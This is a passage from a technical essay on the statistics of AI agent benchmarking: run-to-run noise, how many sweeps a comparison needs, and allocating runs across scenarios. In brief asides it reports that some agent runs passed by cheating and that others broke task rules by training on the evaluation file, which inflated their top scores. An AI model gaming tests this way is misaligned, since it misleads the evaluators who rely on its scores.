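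Some of that range is due to chance. Dong and colleagues estimate that, apart from chance, the rejection rates differ between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the results reduced the top tier from 23 agents to five and reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. These corrections assume that the stricter tests are right.

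Scorers also reject some correct work. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of OSWorld that found about one in six runs scored as failures should have passed.

Pass/fail scoring can also hide real differences by discarding information. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests with numerical scores, and its official score puts the top ten models in three tiers. When Dong and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became one tier. When a run had to match the contest winner to pass, the newest models split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest.

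Their alternative gives zero to an invalid run and otherwise scores it as

log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

where J is the measured quantity, such as a speedup or a contest score. J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong reference, usually a human expert. The score cannot fall below 0 or exceed 3. If the baseline speedup is 1 and the reference is 4, a speedup of 16 scores 2. On ALE-Bench this score restored the three tiers. It does not always help: on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring gave four tiers and the graded score three.

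Dong and colleagues also re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and compare it with a threshold. Four models attempted each task three times. Three of the models tied on pass/fail scoring, although their solutions sometimes differed greatly in quality. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, all three passed every run, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 for the other two.

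The overall ranking gained less from the measured quantities, which separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three under pass/fail scoring. The additional pair was no longer separated when Dong and colleagues compared only passing runs. The measurements also helped expose a scoring fault, because two GPT-5.3-Codex runs that had passed by cheating both had conspicuous values for the measured quantity.

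## What repeated runs have shown about noise, and how many are worth buying

How many runs are worth buying depends on how much results vary from run to run, which several groups have now measured by repeating agent evaluations. Bjarnason and colleagues produced the largest data set, with 60,000 runs. They tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, and swept the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times in each of the 12 settings. The best and worst sweeps within a setting differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting.

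A range like this grows with the number of sweeps. The highest and lowest of ten are on average about three standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is the better figure for planning:

| Model and scaffold | SD at the recommended temperature | SD at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
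| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature zero did not reduce the noise in any of the six pairs. It may not have increased the noise either, since chance could produce even the rise in noise from 0.7 to 1.2 with ten sweeps each. But it did change the scores. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A team that sets the temperature to zero to get steadier results may end up testing a worse configuration.

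A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to a within-scenario variance of 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, close to the 0.117 of configuration A in the invented example. A's scores have a larger standard deviation from sweep to sweep, 7.6 points, only because its benchmark has 20 scenarios instead of 500.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared the transcripts of repeated runs token by token and found that they typically diverged within the first 1%. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

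Early divergence between runs doesn't always affect the outcome, because two runs can word their reasoning differently and both succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify differences between runs, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

### Benchmarks with little run-to-run noise

Some recent agents hardly vary between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at low reasoning effort. Four runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. The published pass rates imply that the agent fully completed 42 tasks in every run, never fully completed six, and failed each of the other two once. This gives a within-scenario variance of 0.008, less than a tenth of A's.

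The noise can also come mostly from a few tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock and temperature zero to make its runs as repeatable as possible. With three runs per task, eight tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation, and the other 25 were almost deterministic. The eight tasks depend on timing, such as downloading a file before its link expires. Extra runs of the other 25 would add almost no information about run noise, which is a reason to give some tasks more runs than others.

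When a language model judges the runs, the scoring itself can add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, repeated its full evaluation three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. When the judge scored a fixed set of transcripts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Standard deviations from three values are very imprecise, but these suggest that the judge contributes a substantial part of the noise. Scoring each transcript several times would reduce that part without new agent runs.

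### Intraclass correlations by type of task

Mustahsan and colleagues used 64 runs per question to measure the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between questions. On GAIA's three levels, from easiest to hardest, the correlations were 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 for GPT-5, both with web search. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-4o had the higher correlation, 0.74 compared with 0.50 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. The correlation therefore depends on the combination of task and configuration, so an evaluator can't look it up by task type alone.

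The paper reports that the correlation settles after 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier GAIA levels and after about 32 on the hardest. Most of this apparent settling occurs because the paper doesn't correct its between-question variance for run noise.

With the correction, far fewer runs are enough. Zhou and colleagues estimated the correlation from two runs on half of their 99 programming problems and compared it with the value from the other half. The estimates were off by 0.10 to 0.11 on average. With all five runs on both halves, the average error was still 0.08, because the two halves contain different problems.

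Intraclass correlations are comparable only if the runs are grouped in the same way. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups runs by configuration within a single task, so a high value there means the configurations differ consistently. When it combines several tasks, it first subtracts each task's average, since differences between tasks would otherwise look like differences between configurations.

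### One task, 52 runs per configuration

A team may care about a single task of its own, with no other scenarios to average out the noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Their 584 runs include 52 of each of six configurations under fixed settings.

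The average scores of these six configurations differed by at most 0.0095, while repeated runs of one configuration typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. If a team compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent would score higher 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair. Switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, but with one run of each, the smaller model would still score higher 28% of the time.

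Three runs were more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. This requires checking the programs for rule violations first, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

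### How many sweeps a comparison needs

The number of sweeps needed to compare two configurations on a fixed benchmark depends on three quantities:

- the true gap between their scores, Δ
- the standard deviation of a one-sweep score, s
- the *power*, which is the probability of detecting the gap if it exists.

With R sweeps of each configuration, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of s√(2/R). A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise would push the observed gap below the threshold half the time. For 80% power the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. So

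Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/R),

and solving for R gives

R = 2 × 2.80² × s²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × s²/Δ².

Halving the gap quadruples the number of sweeps required. With s = 1.5 points, a 2-point gap requires 8.8 sweeps and a 1-point gap requires 35.3, which round up to the 9 and 36 in Bjarnason and colleagues' table.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round 15.7 up to 16 and apply the formula to the differences they observed:

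| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six configurations | 0.0095 | about 20 |
| Larger and smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two agents on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Two agents on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Two agents on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

When the configurations have different amounts of noise, the sum of their one-sweep variances replaces 2s². For A and B, this sum is (0.117 + 0.133)/20 = 0.0125. With the observed gap of 3.3 points, the formula gives

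R = 2.80² × 0.0125/0.0333² ≈ 88 sweeps of each configuration.

That is 3,520 runs in total. In *cua-speedrun*, a run at low reasoning effort cost an average of 11 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash on the ordinary OSWorld tasks and $10 with Claude Opus 5 on the longer OSWorld2 tasks. The comparison would cost about $380 at the first price and $35,000 at the second.

The observed gap of 3.3 points is a poor basis for planning, though, because its standard error is 6.5 points, so the true gap could be much larger, zero or negative. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. If A costs more than B and is worth choosing only if it scores at least 10 points higher, 10 sweeps of each are enough. Detecting a 5-point gap requires 40 sweeps of each, and a 1-point gap about 980. The three existing sweeps have 80% power only for gaps of 18 points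 or more.

The formula also assumes that s is known, which matters most when R is small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one sweep of each agent is enough to detect a 10-point gap, but s can't be estimated from one sweep of each, so it has to come from earlier data. With two sweeps of each, the team could estimate s from the four scores, but so roughly that the observed gap would have to exceed 4.3 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96.

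It is better to estimate s from the variation within scenarios than from the spread of the sweep scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared the two methods on simulated results for 100 questions with five runs each, where every run had a 50% chance of success. The variance estimate based on the five sweep scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on variation within questions.

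### The limit of repetition

On a fixed benchmark, enough runs will eventually resolve any gap. For the new-scenario score, repetition reduces only the run-noise part of the variance, (τ² + σ²/R)/N. Zhou and colleagues define the *variance ceiling* as the variance with one run per scenario divided by the variance with infinitely many:

(τ² + σ²)/τ² = 1 + σ²/τ².

This is 1/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Repetition can therefore narrow the interval by at most a fraction 1 − √ρ compared with a single sweep.

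The median ceiling across their models, excluding two with inconsistent settings, was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 14%. The most variable model had a ceiling of 1.71, so its interval would narrow by 23%.

For A the ceiling is 1 + 0.117/0.124 = 1.94, which allows 28%. The table below converts published agent results in the same way. The two SWE-bench rows are rough because they rely on a standard deviation from ten sweeps.

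| Configuration and benchmark | Intraclass correlation | Ceiling | Greatest possible narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 0.93 | 1.08 | 4% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 1 | 0.77 | 1.29 | 12% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | about 0.7 | about 1.4 | about 16% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | about 0.5 | about 2 | about 29% |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 0.50 | 2.0 | 30% |
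| GPT-4o with search, GAIA level 3 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 45% |

A ceiling estimated from a small benchmark is uncertain. A has seven scenarios with mixed results. If the total variance were the same but only five scenarios had mixed results, the estimate would have been about 1.5. With nine, it would have been about 2.7.

Pooling all the runs hides this limit, because the pooled interval keeps shrinking with more runs. The interval is too narrow for new scenarios by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ), and too wide for the fixed benchmark by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). At the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured (ρ = 0.74), the interval for new scenarios is too narrow by a factor of about 2 with five runs, and the factor would be nearly 4 with 20 runs.

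### Why programming problems and agent tasks can differ

Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to programs that a model writes in a single response. Their run noise was also reduced by a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and by problems that were mostly either easy or nearly impossible for a given model. In Wang's comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the runs at temperature 0.8, but from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

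Long agent tasks give runs more chances to diverge. If a task requires 20 steps and each independently succeeds 97% of the time, the agent passes 54% of its runs, which is close to the 50% pass rate where variance is greatest. With the same reliability per step, the agent would pass a one-step task 97% of the time, and its results would vary little.

But agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine the noise. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that earlier studies of repeated runs did not vary task length. It cites GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but all eight attempts at a task succeeded only 25% of the time. A Beta distribution of per-task success rates that fits both figures has an intraclass correlation of about 0.42 and a ceiling of about 2.4, although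 those tasks take only minutes.

GPT-6 Astra's steady results on OSWorld also show that agent tasks need not be noisy. The noise depends mostly on how many scenarios the configuration sometimes passes and sometimes fails. That number can change with each new model, so an old estimate of the ceiling may not apply to the next version of an agent.

### Comparisons gain more from repetition

Repeated runs can help a comparison more than a single score, because pairing removes some of the variance between scenarios but none of the run noise. The true difference between A and B has a variance of 0.044 across scenarios, and one run of each adds noise with a variance of 0.117 + 0.133 = 0.250. The ceiling for their difference is therefore 1 + 0.250/0.044 = 6.7, compared with 1.94 for A's own score.

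| Runs per scenario | Standard error, A on the fixed benchmark | Standard error, A on new scenarios | Standard error, A minus B on new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.9 | 4.7 |

Wang found this pattern in many pairs of language models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from run noise. When two training runs that started from the same model were evaluated on SWE-bench Verified as training progressed, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from run noise.

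The gap between these two training runs was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive stages of training. Averaging five independent runs should have raised it to about 3.6, so the result fits the theory, although the five stages are slightly different models. Two versions of the same agent may behave similarly enough to benefit this much, but unrelated agents probably behave less alike.

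More runs would still not be enough to separate A and B, because even with unlimited runs the standard error would be 4.7 points, which is larger than the 3.3-point gap between them. Detecting that gap on new scenarios with 80% power would take at least 310 scenarios, however many runs each one gets, and about 900 with three runs of each configuration per scenario.

### Runs or new scenarios

If scenarios are already available and only runs cost money, an evaluator interested in the new-scenario score should run as many scenarios as possible once each. With a fixed total of NR runs, the run-noise term σ²/(NR) stays the same however the runs are divided, while τ²/N falls with every added scenario. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same argument, but they ran 50 of FRAMES's 824 questions 64 times each to measure consistency. With that design, GPT-5's average score had a standard error of 4.2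 points. Spreading the same 3,200 runs over 800 questions, four runs each, would have reduced it to about 1.2.

New scenarios are often expensive, however, because someone has to write each task, prepare its starting state and test its scoring rule. Suppose this costs c_s per scenario and each run costs c_r. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c_s + R × c_r) scenarios, and the variance of the new-scenario score is

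(τ² + σ²/R) × (c_s + R × c_r)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which only two depend on R: τ² × c_r × R, which grows with R, and σ² × c_s/R, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

R* = √[(σ²/τ²) × (c_s/c_r)].

For A, σ²/τ² is 0.94. If a new scenario costs as much as 10 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(0.94 × 10) = 3.1. If it costs as much as 100 runs, the best number is 9.7. For the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues use a ratio of 0.28, which gives 1.7 and 5.3. At that ratio, a second run is worth considering only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs.

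The exact choice makes little difference near the optimum. The table shows how much wider A's interval would be for the same budget than with the best whole number of runs:

| Runs per scenario | New scenario costs 10 runs | New scenario costs 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% wider | 28% wider |
| 3 | best | 6% wider |
| 5 | 2% wider | 2% wider |
| 10 | 13% wider | best |

Three runs per scenario is therefore a reasonable default for an agent like A, even if the evaluator knows the costs only roughly. Zhou and colleagues also suggest starting with two or three runs, but mainly because without repeated runs the evaluator can't calculate an interval for the fixed benchmark or judge whether more runs are worthwhile.

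Comparing two configurations justifies more runs per scenario, because the ratio of run noise to scenario variance is higher. For A against B it is 0.250/0.044 = 5.7. Each additional run per scenario has to be done on both configurations, so the formula becomes √[5.7 × c_s/(2c_r)]. This gives about 5 runs of each configuration when a scenario costs as much as 10 runs, and about 17 when it costs as much as 100.

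### Varying the prompt, the judge or the scaffold

Repeating identical runs also leaves out uncertainty about choices that the evaluator made once, such as the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance further. In a simplified version, with N questions, V prompt wordings and R repeats of each combination, the variance of the average is

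σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_interaction/(NV) + σ²_run/(NVR).

The interaction term covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Repeats reduce only the last term, and adding questions or wordings reduces that term too. An evaluator can use a small pilot to estimate the four variances, then calculate where the next model calls would help most.

Messing tested three ways to spend a budget on up to 200 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. Two used a single prompt. The first ran each question three times, and the second ran each question once, so it covered more questions. The third followed the calculation from the pilot, adding questions until none were left and then adding prompt wordings.

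The three-repeat strategy had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-guided strategy. The single-run strategy stopped improving once it had used all the questions, and at larger budgets its error was about twice that of the pilot-guided strategy. Prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the pilot calculation. But once every question is in use, question sampling no longer adds error, and much of the remaining error comes from relying on one wording.

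Repeats added even less in a safety test where language models judged 141 responses. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and lower the standard error by only another 5%. The judges disagreed so much that relying on a single judge was the largest source of error.

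A prompt is part of a configuration, so a team choosing between two finished configurations has no reason to vary it. But many leaderboard readers want to know which model is better regardless of the software around it. For agents, Messing treats the scaffold like a prompt wording. He reanalysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while intervals that include variation between tasks and scaffolds separate none.

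Some scaffolds suit particular models better than others, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Testing two models in only one scaffold therefore adds 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points of uncertainty to the difference between their scores, no matter how many times each scenario runs. Testing them in six scaffolds reduces this uncertainty to 2.0 points.

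## Giving more runs to scenarios with uncertain results

So far every scenario has received the same number of runs, but in configuration A's results, all the visible variation between runs comes from the seven mixed scenarios. An evaluator who can do another 60 runs of A might do better to concentrate them on those seven than to run three more sweeps.

### Neyman allocation

Let scenario i receive rᵢ runs out of a total of T, and let σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) be the standard deviation of a single run. The estimate of the fixed-benchmark score then has variance

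(1/N²) × Σ σᵢ²/rᵢ.

An extra run of scenario i lowers its term in this sum at a rate of about σᵢ²/rᵢ². Whenever two scenarios have different rates, moving a run to the one with the higher rate lowers the variance. At the optimum all the rates are equal, which makes rᵢ proportional to σᵢ:

rᵢ = T × σᵢ / Σ σⱼ.

This is *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who derived it in 1934 for surveys that sample from several groups. Its variance is (Σ σᵢ)²/(N²T), while equal numbers of runs give Σ σᵢ²/(NT). Dividing one by the other gives

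(average of σᵢ)² / (average of σᵢ²).

This ratio is 1 when all scenarios have the same standard deviation, and it falls as the standard deviations become more unequal. A scenario's standard deviation is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.40 at 80%, 0.30 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. A scenario with a 90% pass rate should therefore still get three fifths as many runs as one with a 50% pass rate.

If a run of scenario i costs cᵢ, then by the same argument rᵢ should be proportional to σᵢ/√cᵢ. If two scenarios have the same σ but one costs four times as much per run, it gets half as many runs.

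The benefit applies mainly to the fixed-benchmark score. Run noise makes up only 24% of the variance of A's new-scenario score, so removing a quarter of that noise would lower the standard error from 9.0 to 8.7 points.

### Why a pilot of three runs misleads

The true standard deviations are unknown, so the evaluator usually starts with a small pilot with the same number of runs per scenario, estimates each σᵢ from it, and then divides the remaining runs in proportion to the estimates.

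A's three sweeps can serve as the pilot. The estimated standard deviation is 0.47 for scenarios with pass rates of 1/3 or 2/3, and zero for unanimous scenarios. Neyman allocation would therefore assign all 60 new runs to the seven mixed scenarios, eight or nine to each. According to the formula, the variance from these runs would be 7/20, or 35%, of the variance from three more sweeps.

This 35% is an illusion, because it treats the 13 unanimous scenarios as if their success rates were known exactly.

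Skipping unanimous scenarios can also bias the score. Suppose that every scenario has a true rate of 80%. After three runs, 51.2% of scenarios have three passes, 0.8% have none and 48% are mixed. If the evaluator now repeats only the mixed scenarios, their averages settle at 80%, while the others stay at 100% or 0%. The overall score approaches

0.512 × 100% + 0.48 × 80% + 0.008 × 0% = 89.6%,

which is 9.6 points too high. Calculating the score from the new runs alone would remove the bias, but only if every scenario gets some new runs.

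A similar shortcut did badly on a real agent. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied an analytics agent at Meta that developers test repeatedly on 519 questions. She and Lin reused the old verdict, instead of running the question again, when a question's results had hardly changed over the previous week. Running 69% of the questions and reusing verdicts for the rest gave an average error of 1.54 points in the overall score, compared with 0.93 points for running a random 67% with no reuse. The agent also changed between tests, so luck was not the only reason old verdicts were wrong.

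### A prior or a minimum number of runs

A prior prevents the estimated standard deviation from being zero. The shared Beta prior for A, Beta(0.56, 0.32), gives each scenario a posterior. The evaluator can average p(1 − p) over that posterior, take the square root and use the result in Neyman's formula:

| Passes in three runs | Scenarios | Raw standard deviation | With the shared prior | Total runs each, after 60 more |
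|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 5.8 |

The last column includes the three pilot runs and counts the prior as 0.88 of an imaginary run per scenario. Mixed scenarios get more runs than the rest, but fewer than twice as many. A simple rule with nearly the same effect is to give every unanimous scenario at least half as many runs as a mixed one.

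Under the shared prior, the expected variance with this allocation is 94% of what it would be with three more sweeps. Sending all 60 runs to the mixed scenarios raises it to 107%, so the plan that appeared to offer a large improvement is worse than running three more sweeps. Even an evaluator who knew every true success rate could reduce the variance only to about 74% of the three-sweep value.

Neyman allocation helps more when most success rates are close to 0 or 1. For the prior that Zhou and colleagues fitted to GPT-4.1 on programming problems, three pilot runs per problem allow a reduction to about 84%, and exact knowledge of the success rates would allow a reduction to 43%. For an agent like A, three runs are too few to show which scenarios are noisy.

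### Keeping the weights equal

When scenarios have different numbers of runs, the evaluator must average the runs within each scenario first and then average the scenarios. Suppose A's seven mixed scenarios each get six more runs and their pass rates stay the same. A now has 60 passes in 102 runs, so pooling all the runs gives 58.8%, although the average over scenarios is still 63.3%.

Pooling gives a scenario with nine runs three times the weight of one with three, which moves the score towards the pass rate of the mixed scenarios, usually near 50%. If C's six mixed scenarios also get six more runs each, its pooled score rises from 35.0% to 40.6%. The gap between A and C shrinks from 28.3 points to 18.2, even though no scenario's pass rate has changed.

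The variance estimate needs care as well. With unequal run counts, the natural formula is

(1/N²) × Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/(rᵢ − 1).

The formula gives A a standard error of 2.2 points after the 42 extra runs. But under the shared prior, the 13 unanimous scenarios alone contribute about 2.5 points of uncertainty, which the formula counts as zero. When every scenario has three runs, the formula overestimates the variance of the mixed scenarios, which on average makes up for the zeros. Extra runs on only the mixed scenarios shrink that overestimate but leave the zeros in place, so the standard error comes out too low.

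### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators can also save runs by stopping once the results are precise enough. *optstop*, a Python package from the UK AI Security Institute, automates this. Its main rule, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), is to stop when a 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrower than a chosen threshold. The package applies this rule to each test item and to each combination of model and task, so it can stop repeating one item or end a whole evaluation. It also stops when more data barely narrow the interval.

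A scenario that passes all three of its runs still counts as uncertain, because the package's formula gives it an interval about 50 points wide.

The package is more cautious when success is rare, because an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts may pose a danger that one that never succeeds does not. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. Pilditch tested this factor on simulated data in which 0.65% of 2,000 trials succeeded. The package stopped after 120 trials and estimated a success rate of 2.7% without the factor, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it.

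The main test had nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. The evaluation ran all the planned trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. With a threshold of 5 points, optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials. The scores at the stopping points differed from the scores from all the trials by 0.6 points on average and by at most 2.2.

In all nine settings, the models answered exam and mathematics questions or did writing tasks, and none involved an agent. The largest savings came from writing tasks with continuous scores, where each result carries more information than a pass or a fail. The three pass/fail settings saved 59% to 84%. Ten runs of 200 items also leave much more room for savings than three runs of 20 scenarios. A's 97% interval for the fixed-benchmark score is about 19 points wide, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 44 sweeps,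 so the width rule would never stop an evaluation with three planned sweeps early.

In a separate simulation without early stopping, the package's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates a population average. The main cause seems to be that the intervals describe the average over the tested items, but the simulation compared them with the population average. With the simulation's settings, that mismatch alone would reduce coverage to about 82%. The reported average interval width of 7 points also fits this explanation.

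### The best allocation depends on the target

An evaluator can also choose each run in light of all the earlier ones. If a scenario's posterior is Beta(α, β) and n = α + β, one more run reduces the variance of its success rate by an average of

αβ / [n²(n + 1)²].

Always running the scenario with the largest value leads to roughly the same allocation as Neyman's formula, but the estimates improve as runs are added. For A, the rule starts with the mixed scenarios. Once those have about seven runs each, the next run is more useful on a scenario that passed all three of its pilot runs.

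Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use a rule of this kind to estimate a different quantity, the number of scenarios whose true success rate exceeds a threshold such as 90%. Neyman allocation gives many runs to a scenario that passes half the time, but a few failures are enough to show that its rate is below 90%. Their rule instead gives runs to scenarios whose success rates could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

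On 15 simulated household tasks and 27 questions from GAIA, the rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than equal allocation. It saved no runs on a set of harmful requests that the model almost always refused, because the scenarios hardly differed.

How much the adaptive rule helps depends on what counts as the right answer. Kher and colleagues measured errors against their own Bayesian model's estimate after all 20 stored runs of each scenario. On GAIA, after an average of ten runs per question, equal allocation had 3.4 times the error of the adaptive rule. The ratio was only 1.1 when they instead measured errors against the number of questions whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, but that number is also noisy with 20 runs per question.

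*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies language models that rate the same response differently each time. Its method, ROBIN-HOOD, aims to limit the largest error in any response's average rating. It always requests the next rating for the response whose estimated variance divided by its number of ratings is largest, so each response gets ratings in proportion to its variance, not its standard deviation.

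Allocating runs in proportion to each scenario's variance is the wrong method for estimating an overall score, because it gives the average the same variance as equal allocation. Suppose T runs are divided among N scenarios, and scenario i has variance σᵢ² and gets rᵢ = Tσᵢ²/Σσⱼ² runs. Every term σᵢ²/rᵢ then equals Σσⱼ²/T, so the variance of the average is Σσⱼ²/(NT). Giving each scenario T/N runs produces the same variance.

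For its intended target, the method worked well on 1,000 responses, with about the same worst error after 50,000 ratings as equal allocation had after 100,000. But it first needed a warm-up of about 20 ratings per response. When Saha and colleagues shortened this to about 11, the error stopped falling, and after 50,000 ratings it was no better than with equal allocation. This is probably because some responses received identical ratings throughout the warm-up. The method allows for uncertainty by multiplying the estimated variance by a factor, so an estimate of zero stays zero and the response never gets another rating. This problem would be far more common with three runs per scenario.

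### When the statistical model is wrong

Adaptive allocation uses a statistical model to estimate where uncertainty remains, so a wrong model can harm its results more than those of equal allocation. Kher and colleagues tested this with two language models as judges, which rated responses from 1 to 5. They simulated ratings from each judge's actual probabilities, so they knew the true values. With a flexible model that gives each rating its own probability, adaptive allocation matched the final accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% fewer ratings. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the true value in 98% to 100% of simulations.

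They also tried a model that assumes each response has one underlying quality and that ratings scatter around it in a bell curve. One judge gave some responses mostly very high or very low ratings, which a single bell curve cannot represent. The adaptive rule concentrated on these responses. As the data accumulated, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and coverage fell to between 13% and 23%.

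This error is less likely with pass/fail results, because a single success probability fully describes independent runs of a scenario. The prior can still be wrong, and it affects the estimate most when a scenario has few runs.

### Repeating a random selection

Another way to avoid being misled by unanimous results is to choose which tasks to repeat before seeing any results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a benchmark of 880 tasks, with five runs planned for each but a budget of only 1,100 runs in total. The method runs every task once, then repeats 220 randomly chosen tasks. The score is an average over tasks, with each task weighted equally.

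The repeated scenarios show how consistent the model is. Two independent runs of scenario i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the disagreement rate estimates the within-scenario variance. Because the repeated scenarios are chosen at random, this is also a fair estimate for the scenarios run only once. Cheng and colleagues use the number of disagreements to compute a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage, without any assumption about how the results arise.

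The method was tested on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For 15 of 16 model configurations, its intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random from all 4,400. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. Part of this reduction comes from covering every task, since a random draw misses some tasks and repeats others.

The method did much worse on recorded agent runs, where its intervals were narrower than those from random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. It also needs many tasks, because guaranteed coverage requires a wide safety margin. In an artificial benchmark of 128 tasks, with about a tenth of them repeated and no disagreements, one version of the interval was 31% wider than the random-sampling interval, but with 512 tasks it was 34% narrower. A benchmark with 20 scenarios is too small for these intervals, although repeating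 randomly chosen scenarios is still a sound way to estimate run noise.

The interval also estimates a slightly different quantity from the fixed-benchmark score. It covers the average over the 4,400 planned runs, not over unlimited runs. Extending it to unlimited runs with the paper's method would widen it by about 2 points on each side and lower its guaranteed coverage from 95% to 90%.

### Testing only scenarios of middling difficulty

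All the methods above estimate some property of the whole benchmark. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, instead proposes running new agents only on the tasks that other agents passed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. On seven agent benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

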